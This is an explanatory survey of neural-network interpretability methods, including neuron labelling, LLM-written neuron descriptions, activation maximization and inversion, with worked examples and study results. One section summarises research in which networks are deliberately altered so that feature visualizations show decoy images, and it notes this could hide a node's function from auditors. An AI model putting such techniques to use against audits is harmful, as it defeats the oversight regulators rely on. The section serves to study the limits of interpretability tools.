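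To check the labels, the researchers showed people 15 images per node, with the most active patches highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. They tested a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, and included only nodes that people could interpret consistently. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early nodes respond to, and the method can only use labels from Broden. For example, it labelled one node "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

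Bau and colleagues also used the method to re-examine the 2013 finding that random directions look as meaningful as neurons. They randomly rotated AlexNet's last convolutional layer, making each new node a mixture of all 256 old ones. A rotated network produces the same outputs if the later layers are adjusted to match, but the number of different concepts that matched at least one node fell by 80%. In this network, neurons match human concepts far better than random directions do. This measurement is stronger evidence than a viewer's impression of a handful of pictures.

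Bau and another group of colleagues updated the method in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). Feucht and Bau explain that the update replaced the hand-drawn outlines with a segmentation model, which labels the parts of any image, and changed the threshold to the top 1%. The 512 nodes in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The network had been trained with labels for scenes, such as "kitchen", but not for objects.

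### Combining concepts

The best single label for a node can still be badly misleading. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) describe a node in a scene classifier that Network Dissection labels "bullring", with a score of 0.05. They let the label be a formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The best formula they found with ten concepts scores 0.17 and includes pitches, baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields. The node responds to sports grounds in general, including bullrings.

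There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. The program scores every concept alone and keeps the ten best. It extends each of those with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach the maximum length. Increasing that maximum from one concept to ten raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099. Some rise was certain, since a search that allows ten concepts also allows one. Even at 0.099, most of the two regions' combined area lies outside their overlap.

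The formulas also need interpretation. One was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", three seemingly unrelated things whose pictures show vertical rails, a concept that isn't in Broden. The researchers went through 128 nodes by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

The method also exposed shortcuts in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One neuron was active when the second sentence mentioned eating, sitting or sleeping, and it pushed the model towards the answer "contradiction", which often goes with "sleeping" in the training data. The better a simple formula matched a neuron in this model, the less accurate the model was when the neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the image classifier, a better match went with higher accuracy (0.31). A node may be easy to describe because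 it follows a crude rule.

Later work has relaxed some of the method's limits. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide a neuron's values into several ranges and find a formula for each, not just for the highest range. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model to outline the concepts in the pictures, so a user who suspects that a neuron responds to vertical rails can add them to the list without paying anyone to label thousands of pictures.

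Beam search can also miss the best formula, because a concept that looks poor at the first step may be valuable at the third. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, solved this problem within certain limits. For each unfinished formula, their program calculates the highest score that any extension could reach, and discards the formula if that is below a score already known to be achievable. When no formulas are left to extend, the best one found is optimal. The guarantee covers formulas up to a fixed length, usually three concepts, that are built by adding one concept at a time without repeats. It also applies only to the chosen images, concept list and threshold.

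On Broden, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of the nodes tested in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. Where the formulas differed, the guaranteed search raised the average score only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet. It took about 96 minutes per node, so a layer of 512 nodes would take 34 days, one node at a time. The researchers' own faster beam search took two minutes per node, which makes it the better choice for most purposes.

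Two formulas can also have the same score but different meanings. For one node, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the node ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no pictures of a ball pit in a dining room to support that. The guaranteed method returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the dining-room exception only to flowers, where the pictures can confirm it.

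### Descriptions written by language models

Text has no outlines to compare with, and a fixed list of concepts would leave out most of what people write about. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL in the OpenAI project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain the method in *Automated Interpretability*. One model, the explainer, receives text with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description. A second model, the simulator, receives only the description and some new text, and predicts the activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

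Suppose the description is "days of the week" and the new text is "We met on Tuesday". The neuron's real values on the four words are 0, 1, 1 and 6, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 2 and 10. The correlation is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, because the two sets of numbers rise and fall together, even though their scales differ. The description "Tuesday" could have produced the same predictions, so the score can't distinguish the two descriptions unless the new text includes other days.

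OpenAI used GPT-4 in both roles and showed it the five excerpts with the highest activations. Most descriptions scored poorly. In its announcement, reprinted in AI Singapore's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024), the company said that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description using the neuron's activations on them.

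A method that Transluce published in 2024 still gave each neuron one description. More recent methods try to find several. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRISM, which takes 1,000 excerpts spread evenly through the top 1% of a node's range and sorts them by meaning into five groups. A language model then labels each group. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning turned out to respond to numbers and time periods, and also to "a" and "an".

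To score a label, the researchers have another language model write ten texts about the concept, then count how often those texts activate the node more strongly than random texts do. A useless label scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Nodes | Average of PRISM's five labels | Best of the five | One description from an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.64 (OpenAI's) |
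| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small learned features | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma learned features | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The 0.85 that Kopf and colleagues emphasise comes from choosing the best of five labels for each neuron after seeing the scores. If a neuron had five meanings and PRISM had found them all, all five labels should score well. In practice, their average score is about the same as that of OpenAI's single description. Part of the problem is that PRISM always makes five groups, even for a node with one meaning. The results in the table are also discouraging for learned features, although the table compares them with neurons in different models.

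*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) doesn't fix the number of meanings a neuron can have. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions of the top examples, then splits them into single claims, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'." The program groups similar claims and improves one from each group. It writes eight new versions, keeps whichever predicts the neuron's activations best, and repeats this up to five times.

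The researchers ran NeuronScope on 200 neurons in each of four layers in three models. The rewriting raised the average correlation by about 0.05 in Llama 3.1 8B, to between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the layer. In Gemma 2 2B it rose by 0.06 to 0.10, to between 0.55 and 0.66, and in Qwen3-4B by about 0.10, to between 0.56 and 0.59. The only numerical comparison is with NeuronScope without the rewriting, so the results don't show that NeuronScope beats other methods. Some of the gain may also come from choosing versions by the same measure used for the final score. Even at the best result, 0.66, the predictions account for less than half of the variation, because the share they account for is the square of the correlation.

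NeuronScope found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama and a little over two in the other models. These counts depend on how finely one divides a meaning, so they may not contradict Cammarata's claim that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Liu and colleagues print a few of their descriptions beside ones made with Transluce's method. For one neuron, Transluce's method gave the names of certain American cities, such as Corvallis, Stillwater and Rolla, especially near mentions of a university. NeuronScope gave three meanings: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and any town in the world, which includes the other two. The researchers also chose the neurons that were active most often, which may have broader meanings than most.

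### When the examples come from one dataset

The results of all these methods depend on which inputs the researcher uses. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, first tested neuron 221 in BERT's last layer on questions from the website Quora. The questions that activated it most strongly all asked about the meaning of a song. With sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples began with a date and described an event, such as a football club's plans for a stadium. With sentences from a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

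Any one of these lists would have been convincing. To find out how common the problem was, two people looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons but for only 4 of 29 random sets, so the patterns weren't just imagined. But the patterns differed between datasets, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 across four datasets.

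Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so they form clusters, and that each dataset occupies its own area of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction are likely to come from one cluster, and so share something, even if the direction itself means nothing. In a different dataset, a different cluster lies furthest along the same direction.

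The two readers found patterns just as often for random directions, in 27 of 33 cases. What the BERT study calls neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, which there is no special reason to expect to be meaningful, so this result need not conflict with the rotation test on AlexNet. It is also weaker evidence against neurons in the strict sense than it first appears, though the warning about datasets applies to any node.

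The researchers recommend testing every description on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that one sufficiently mixed collection may be enough, at least for neurons that promote one particular next word, since these should behave consistently in any context. In that study, the top examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of a varied collection of text, which is not many. The paper accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values only in one kind of text. Ranking the inputs separately within each source is safer and takes no extra computing. Running the same procedure on a few random directions shows how convincing a meaningless list can look.

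### When a node responds to something missing

A node can also have a high value because something isn't there. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's value. A neuron can do this if it has a negative weight from an earlier node that detects the concept and something else raises its value.

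In one experiment, a tiny network was trained to tell pictures that contain a green pixel from pictures that don't. The output for "no green" had a positive weight from a node that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight from one that responds to green. The pictures that produced the highest values for this output therefore show red and blue pixels, and nobody looking at them would guess that the output depends on green. The pictures with the lowest values do show green, so the remedy is to inspect both ends of the ranking, using values from before the nonlinear function.

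In larger networks, the researchers took the 100 images that activated each channel most and pasted a small patch into a corner. In VGG19, an image classifier, the average activation was 2.98 with no patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch from the bottom of the channel's list. Patches based on the NOT terms in Mu and Andreas's formulas lowered activation no more than random ones. A NOT term shows only that the node's region and the concept rarely overlap, not that the concept suppresses the node.

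Channels often seem to distinguish similar classes by the absence of certain features. For example, a channel that helps a network recognise Border collies has a lower value when the image contains features of a Leonberger, another breed of dog.

This matters when someone tries to stop a network from using a misleading clue. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a coloured patch beside it. A network penalised for using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion still used its absence as evidence of a malignant one, and correctly classified only 17% of malignant lesions when they had a patch. Penalising both uses raised this to 43%, but the resulting network correctly classified 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, so it still partly relied on the clue.

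## Generating the input that a node responds to most

Ranking a dataset can only find inputs that are already in it. If every photograph that strongly activates a node shows a boat on water, the ranking can't show whether the node responds to the boat or the water. Activation maximization avoids this problem by making a new input. It starts with random noise and adjusts the noise until the node's value is as high as possible. Researchers also call this feature visualization, and they use it mostly on image networks.

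### Following the gradient

The method uses the gradient of the node's activation with respect to the input. This is a list that gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training also uses gradients, but it adjusts the weights and leaves the input alone. Here the weights stay fixed and the input changes:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
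2. Run the network and record the node's activation.
3. Compute the gradient.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Go back to step 2, and repeat hundreds or thousands of times.

If x is the image, a(x) the node's activation and η the step size, each round replaces x with

x + η∇a(x)

For an image with only two pixels and a node a = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), the gradient is (2, −1) whenever the node is active. At (0.5, 0.5), the activation is 0.5. A step of size 0.1 moves the image to (0.7, 0.4) and raises the activation to 1.0. If the ReLU has set the node to zero, the gradient is also zero and the image never changes, so maximizing the weighted sum before the ReLU is safer.

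The target can also be a whole channel or an output class. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) mostly maximized channels, and published a picture for every channel in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). For an output class such as "dog", they got better pictures by maximizing the network's raw score for the class than by maximizing its probability. The probabilities add up to one, so the easiest way to raise the probability of "dog" is often to make the other classes less likely, which doesn't necessarily make the picture look more like a dog.

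Google's DeepDream, which became popular online in 2015, maximizes the sum of the squares of a whole layer's activations, usually starting from a photograph. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so the nodes that are already most active have the most influence on each step. If a cloud slightly activates some nodes for animal faces, each step makes the cloud look a little more like an animal, and after enough steps the sky is full of animals. These pictures give an impression of what a layer responds to, but they don't show what any single node contributes.

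### Why the first results look like noise

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximization for deep networks in 2009, with very few constraints on the image. On an image classifier like GoogLeNet, the unconstrained method produces a picture full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the node. Traces of what the node normally detects may appear if the process runs long enough, but these patterns still dominate the picture.

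The number of pixels is one likely reason that a generated image can contain patterns with no recognisable shape. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 numbers, and tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the activation without forming a visible shape. Adversarial examples, which are photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer, seem to be closely related. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say that nobody fully understands the patterns, but they attribute part of the problem to layers that skip positions as they move across the image. Some pixels then feed into more calculations than their neighbours, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern.

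Most remedies limit which images the method can produce. The simplest way to do this is to subtract a penalty, so that the method looks for the image

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) is large for images that look unnatural in some chosen respect, and λ sets how much this counts against the activation.

### What each remedy adds

A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1, so the penalty favours smooth areas over speckle. Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi introduced this use of it in 2015. Blurring the image slightly after every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, which many early nodes respond to.

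The program can also shift the image randomly by a few pixels before each step, and it may rotate or resize it slightly. Even very small shifts greatly reduce noise, because a noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops activating the node when it moves, while an eye or a wheel still activates it.

Describing the image by its frequencies instead of its pixels also helps. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad to very fine, and the program can adjust the strength of each one. Natural images have much more energy in the broad waves, so the program scales the waves to make a step of the same size count equally at every frequency. It also separates colours that usually vary together. These changes alter the path of the search but not where the node's response peaks. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert couldn't tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different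 peaks, but it reduced the noise even without the other remedies. Their standard method combined it with two rounds of random shifts, of up to 16 and 8 pixels, as well as rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes in size of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps.

The strongest constraint comes from a generator network, which Anh Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016. A generator learns from a large collection of photographs to turn a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic picture. The program then changes the code instead of the pixels, so every result looks more or less like a photograph. But it is hard to tell which parts of the picture the node responds to. If the picture shows a dog on a lawn, the node may respond only to the dog, and the generator may have added the grass because its training photographs of dogs usually included it.

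Every constraint that makes the generated image easier to read can therefore also make it misleading. Without any constraint, the image shows only what raises the node's activation, but it is usually unreadable. A very strong constraint makes it as easy to read as a photograph from the dataset, but the image can then, like a photograph, include details that don't raise the activation.

A single picture can also show too little of what a node responds to. For one GoogLeNet channel, the method produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several pictures at once and added a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to respond mostly to fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent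 with this, and included a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. For a well-known neuron that responds to both cats and cars, the same technique produced pictures of both. However, rewarding differences can also add details that are unrelated to the node, such as eyes.

### Whether the pictures help people

Striking pictures don't necessarily help people predict what a node will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels from InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one very weakly, and had to say which was which. To help them, they had reference images for the same channel, either generated pictures or other photographs from the extremes of its activation range. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

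| Reference images | Correct with generated images | Correct with natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest (10 participants) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest (second experiment, 23 participants) | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest image only (second experiment) | About 65% | 73% |

Participants did little better than chance without any reference images, so the generated pictures did help. But the photographs, included only as a baseline, helped clearly more. Participants answered correctly 82% of the time with generated pictures and 92% with photographs. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it 64% and 84% of the time, respectively. They also answered an average of 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. People familiar with such networks did no better than people who weren't, and choosing channels known for their clear pictures made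 no significant difference.

One objection is that the test favoured photographs, because the two images to be judged were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. This is reasonable for someone studying an ordinary classifier, but less so for someone worried about unusual inputs, because the dataset may contain no similar photographs. The experiment doesn't show which kind of reference image would help more with such inputs.

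In a much larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked whether bigger or more modern networks have nodes that are easier to understand. They gave online workers the same task and collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 nodes in nine networks. About 76,000 of the responses passed all their quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and the training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million.

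None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest. With natural reference images, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. Natural images helped more than generated ones in every network where both were tested. Generated images worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50, as we would expect if vulnerability to adversarial examples is related to the difficulty of interpreting generated images, but natural images still worked better for both.

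Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder in two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the node's range, which still activate it very strongly. Accuracy with natural reference images fell sharply, and accuracy with generated images fell almost to chance. It seems people can learn to recognise a node's most extreme inputs without understanding much about its general behaviour.

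Cammarata's more optimistic conclusion about his updated InceptionV1 may be compatible with these results, because his network had a different design and he judged whether a neuron had a clear meaning, not how it would respond to new photographs. The largest network in the 2023 study is also small by current standards. But predicting responses is harder to pass by chance than judging meaning, so it would be useful to run that test on his network.

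### Pictures that have nothing to do with the node's normal behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls a network can make its nodes produce almost any picture. Their method relies on the fact that generated images look very different from photographs. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that could tell the two apart with 99.49% accuracy, and used its answer to switch a node between two behaviours. In simplified form, the altered node computes

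a = ReLU(f − ke) + ReLU(d − k(1 − e))

Here f is the original node's value, d is the value of a decoy node, k is a large constant, and e is 0 for a photograph and 1 for a generated image. If f is 3, d is 7 and k is 100, the altered node has the original node's value, 3, on a photograph and the decoy's value, 7, on a generated image. Activation maximization therefore produces the decoy's picture, which in one case the researchers chose to be the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on photographs fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

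A second method needs no classifier. Generated images usually activate a node far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added a component that stays at zero until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. The images generated for all 512 nodes in one layer of ResNet-50 were then nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

A company could use these tricks during an audit to hide what a node does from a regulator who relied on generated pictures. But the tricks require someone to alter the network deliberately, so they don't show that the pictures are wrong for ordinary networks.

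Geirhos and colleagues generated a picture for each output class of an unaltered InceptionV1 and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those produced by photographs. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for photographs of crocodiles were about as similar to those for photographs of flowers or pizza as to those for the generated crocodile. The similarity to the generated crocodile rose only in the last third. The network may therefore process the generated picture differently from a photograph, even though both activate the same output, which makes the picture poor evidence of how the network recognises real crocodiles. The comparison covered only output classes, and a node nearer the input has fewer layers before it in which the processing can differ.

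They also found that 156 channels in an ordinary ResNet-50, or 0.69%, were not active on any training image. The generated pictures for these channels looked just like those for the other channels. A picture can therefore look meaningful even when its channel plays no part in classifying the training images.

The paper also proves a limit on what the method can guarantee. Someone who knows only a node's highest and lowest values, and the inputs that produce them, can't be sure of its value on any other input. For neural networks in general, they can't even be sure whether that value will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. The proof works by finding a second function that has the same extremes but behaves differently elsewhere. This result describes the worst case, and real nodes are evidently more predictable, since participants in the experiments did much better than chance on strongly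 activating photographs.

People who use the method can reply, with some justification, that they never meant it to be used alone. *Feature Visualization* warned in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and its own examples compare generated pictures with photographs. Four months later, Google said that the method was missing an explanation of how neurons connect to what the network does in practice. Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that their findings don't make the method a "dead end". Checking against photographs would also expose both of their tricks, because the altered nodes still respond normally to photographs, and the photographs they respond to most would look nothing like the *Mona Lisa*.

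However, if a generated picture needs photographs to confirm it, it is least trustworthy when no suitable photographs exist, which is also when it would be most useful. Its best use is probably to suggest a hypothesis that the researcher can test with new images, for example that the node responds to the boat and not the water.

### Generating a range of inputs

More recent methods no longer look for a single best image. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the best image is bound to be unusual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads. Similarly, the highest-scoring image can be quite unlike the images that normally activate a node.

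They instead ask how the range of natural images would have to change for the node's average activation to reach a chosen level. Many changes would achieve this, so they choose the one that departs least from natural images, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The answer has a simple form:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βa(x)) ÷ Z

Here p(x) is the probability of an image among natural images, q(x) is its new probability, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. A higher target requires a larger β. If β is 1, an image with an activation of 3 becomes about 20 times as likely as before, relative to an image with an activation of 0. Strange images remain rare unless their activations are extremely high. This method also has no cutoff, whereas collecting every image above a threshold would give mostly images that are only just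 above it.

To draw images from this distribution, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, they also adjust the image to raise the activation. They tried this on 100 learned features from the vision model DINOv3. Four people saw four images per feature without knowing which method had made them, and rated how clearly the images shared a meaning, from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO, a recent form of activation maximization. Two AI models also rated the new method higher on the same images.

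This is encouraging, but raters judged how clear the images were, not what would activate the feature. A diffusion model tends to make clear pictures whatever the target. The ratings also left out the natural examples that had done best in the earlier experiments, so we can't tell whether the new images would beat them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to natural images may hide unnatural patterns that affect the model. Their method is also slower than ordinary activation maximization and needs more memory.

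Another approach is to find which changes to an input barely affect a node's value. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called Stretch-and-Squeeze. It starts with an image that strongly activates a node and searches for images that are as different from it as possible while keeping the node's value close to the original. The difference can be measured in the pixels or in the activations of an earlier layer.

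A generator turns codes of 4,096 numbers into images, and the program records how the network responds to each image. An evolutionary algorithm then uses the codes that produced the strongest responses to create the next batch. This method is slower than following a gradient, but it needs only the recorded responses, so in principle it could also work on cells in a living brain.

Tausani and colleagues applied this method to 77 output nodes of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. The images it found differed from the originals in their pixels more than two ordinary photographs typically differ, yet the nodes kept about two thirds of their activation on average. For a node that responds to cups, maximizing the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximizing the difference in a middle layer changed texture and colour, and doing so in a deep layer changed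 the viewpoint or added more cups. The node therefore still responds to some extent after all these changes, which a single picture of an ideal cup wouldn't show.

In a test, 25 people sorted such images into 12 categories. They recognised images from the adversarially trained network more often than images from a standard one, but the advantage shrank when the images were generated by maximizing differences in deeper layers. This problem was not apparent with the single best images, since people recognised those from the adversarially trained network about as well as real photographs.

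### Why text is harder

Activation maximization depends on being able to change an input slightly. This is possible with images because image files usually store 256 brightness levels, so rounding to the nearest level changes a pixel by at most 0.2% of its range. Text can't be adjusted this finely because there are no intermediate steps between words such as "cat" and "car".

A researcher can still compute a gradient for a token's embedding, the list of numbers that the model uses to represent it, and change those numbers to raise the node's activation. But the result will almost never be the embedding of a real token. Replacing it with the nearest real token may return the original token, or a different one that lowers the activation. Trying every possible text is also impractical, because GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, which makes about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens.

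A better approach is to use the gradient only to shortlist replacements for each token, then run the model on each one and keep the one that activates the node most. This produces real tokens, but they may form a meaningless string, the text equivalent of noise in images. Random shifts and smoothness penalties have no obvious counterpart in text, so the researcher would need another language model to keep the result readable. As before, it would then be unclear which model the content came from.

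Discrete inputs do have an advantage because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, words give researchers ready-made units of meaning to match with a model's nodes, while images don't. It is also easy to search a large body of text for examples. A textbook chapter also called *Feature Visualization* describes neurons in a text network that responded at the ends of lines or inside web addresses. Researchers found these neurons by going through activations on the training data, without generating any text.

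## Turning signals near the input back into pictures, sound or text

Near the input, a network has changed a picture so little that researchers can sometimes reconstruct it from the activations. They call this inversion. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with a brightness of 7 on the left and 3 on the right. One node computes their sum, 10, and another computes left minus right, 4. We can then recover the left pixel as (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 and the right pixel as (10 − 4) / 2 = 3, although neither node recorded the brightness of a single pixel.

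If we swap the pixels, the sum is still 10 but the difference is −4, which a ReLU turns into 0. The same calculation now gives half of 10 + 0 and half of 10 − 0, so both pixels come out as 5 and the edge between them disappears. A third node that computes right minus left restores the edge. Its value is 4, so the true difference must be −4, and the calculation gives 3 and 7. A ReLU therefore discards a node's negative values, but the layer can keep that information if another node computes the same quantity with the opposite sign.

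Many image networks also have pooling layers, which shrink a grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block. If a block contains 0, 9, 2 and 1, the next layer receives 9. It would also receive 9 from a block containing 9, 0, 0 and 0, so the 9 shows that a pattern occurred somewhere in the block but not where. Overlapping blocks can narrow the position down, though usually not to one spot.

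### Projecting activations back through the layers

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to show which part of a photograph had activated a node. They ran the photograph through the network, chose one activation and set the rest of its layer to zero. They then worked back towards the pixels, repeating three steps for each layer:

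1. Unpool. On the way up, the program notes which position in each block held the largest value. On the way back, it puts the value in that position and zeros in the others, so the first block above becomes 0, 9, 0, 0.
2. Rectify. It sets negative values to zero, as the ReLU did on the way up.
3. Filter. It spreads each value over the node's inputs in proportion to the node's weights.

The difference node in the two-pixel example has weights of 1 and −1, so multiplying its value of 4 by those weights gives 4 for the left pixel and −4 for the right. The result is a picture of the edge that the node responds to, not the original pixel values of 7 and 3.

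Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine strongest activations of each channel. One channel in the fifth layer responded most to pieces of photographs that seemed to have little in common, and the projections showed it was responding to the grass behind the objects. As a check, they moved a grey square across some photographs. When it covered the region that appeared in the projection, the channel's activity dropped sharply.

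These pictures contain more detail than the activations alone could supply, because the recorded positions come from the original photograph. Someone who saved only one layer's activations couldn't make the pictures. Networks without max pooling have no such positions to record. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method doesn't always work well in these networks, and uses the pattern of active ReLUs instead. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows that the projection is close to the gradient of the node's activation with respect to the pixels. A deconvnet is therefore best at showing which parts of a particular photograph mattered to a node.

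### Searching for an image with the same activations

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, needed only the saved activations and the network itself. Their program starts from noise and changes the image until its activations match the saved ones. It looks for

x* = argmin [|Φ(x) − Φ₀|² ÷ |Φ₀|² + λR(x)]

Here Φ₀ is the list of saved activations, Φ(x) is the list that the current image produces, and R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images, such as the total variation penalty used in activation maximization. A follow-up paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015), treats activation maximization as another case of the same kind of search.

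In the two-pixel example, the search can give different answers depending on where it starts. Suppose the saved values are 10 for the sum and 0 for left minus right, and there is no third node. If the search starts with pixels of 0 and 4, the difference node already has the right value, so the gradient raises both pixels equally until they reach 3 and 7. If it starts with 0 and 2, it stops at 4 and 6, which match the saved values just as well. The penalty is lower when neighbouring pixels are similar, so it would pull either answer towards 5 and 5.

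Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the same activations several times to see which images are practically equivalent to the network, and so which details its activations don't capture.

### Training a decoder

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network, a decoder, to turn activations into images. Training is slow, but afterwards the decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 6 seconds for the search. It also doesn't need the original network's gradients, so it can work on signals from a system that can't be differentiated, such as a brain.

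They trained the decoder to minimise the squared difference between its pixels and the real ones. Its best output is therefore the average of all the images that could have produced the activations, weighted by how common each image is. If half the training images with activations of 10 and 0 have pixels 3 and 7, and the other half have 1 and 9, the decoder will output 2 and 8, which matches none of them. In a photograph, this averaging looks like blur, which shows where the activations don't determine the details.

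### What is left at each depth

Both teams inverted almost identical versions of AlexNet. The network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, where every neuron takes input from the whole layer below. The last layer has 1,000 nodes, one for each class of image.

| Layers | Search (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | Decoder (Dosovitskiy and Brox) |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layers | Almost the original image | Very similar to the original |
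| Later convolutional layers | Still like a photograph, but increasingly fuzzy | Similar, with fine detail missing |
| First fully connected layer | Parts like those in the original, but not the same ones | Clearly worse, with about twice the pixel error of the last convolutional layer |
| Last layer | Some recognisable parts, sometimes repeated in several places | Blurred, with the right colours and rough positions |

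Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the search's error by how far the activations were from the saved ones, not how far the pixels were from the original, so the error figures seem to contradict the table. The average error is 10% in the first convolutional layer and 19% after the last pooling layer, but only 8.5% in the last layer, where the pictures are worst. Many images can match the last layer closely. With a weaker penalty, the error there fell to 5.3%, and the image barely resembled anything natural.

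The search lost the colours in the later layers, while the decoder recovered them. To test whether the decoder was just guessing each object's usual colour, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to green or blue. They could still recover the colour precisely from the last layer. Hardly any training images can have shown a blue apple, so the colour must have come from the activations.

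The pictures rebuilt from the last layer depended far less on the five highest values, which include the network's answer, than on the small values for the other 995 classes. A log that kept only the top classes would lose most of the picture. In the first fully connected layer, setting every active neuron to the same value hardly changed the result, so the picture depended mostly on which neurons were active, not on how strongly. These results are for one network from 2012 and may not hold for newer ones.

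The size of the later layers explains only part of the loss of detail. When Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's own weights for reconstruction, the pictures from the same layers became much better. Training the network to classify images had led it to discard details that the layers had room for.

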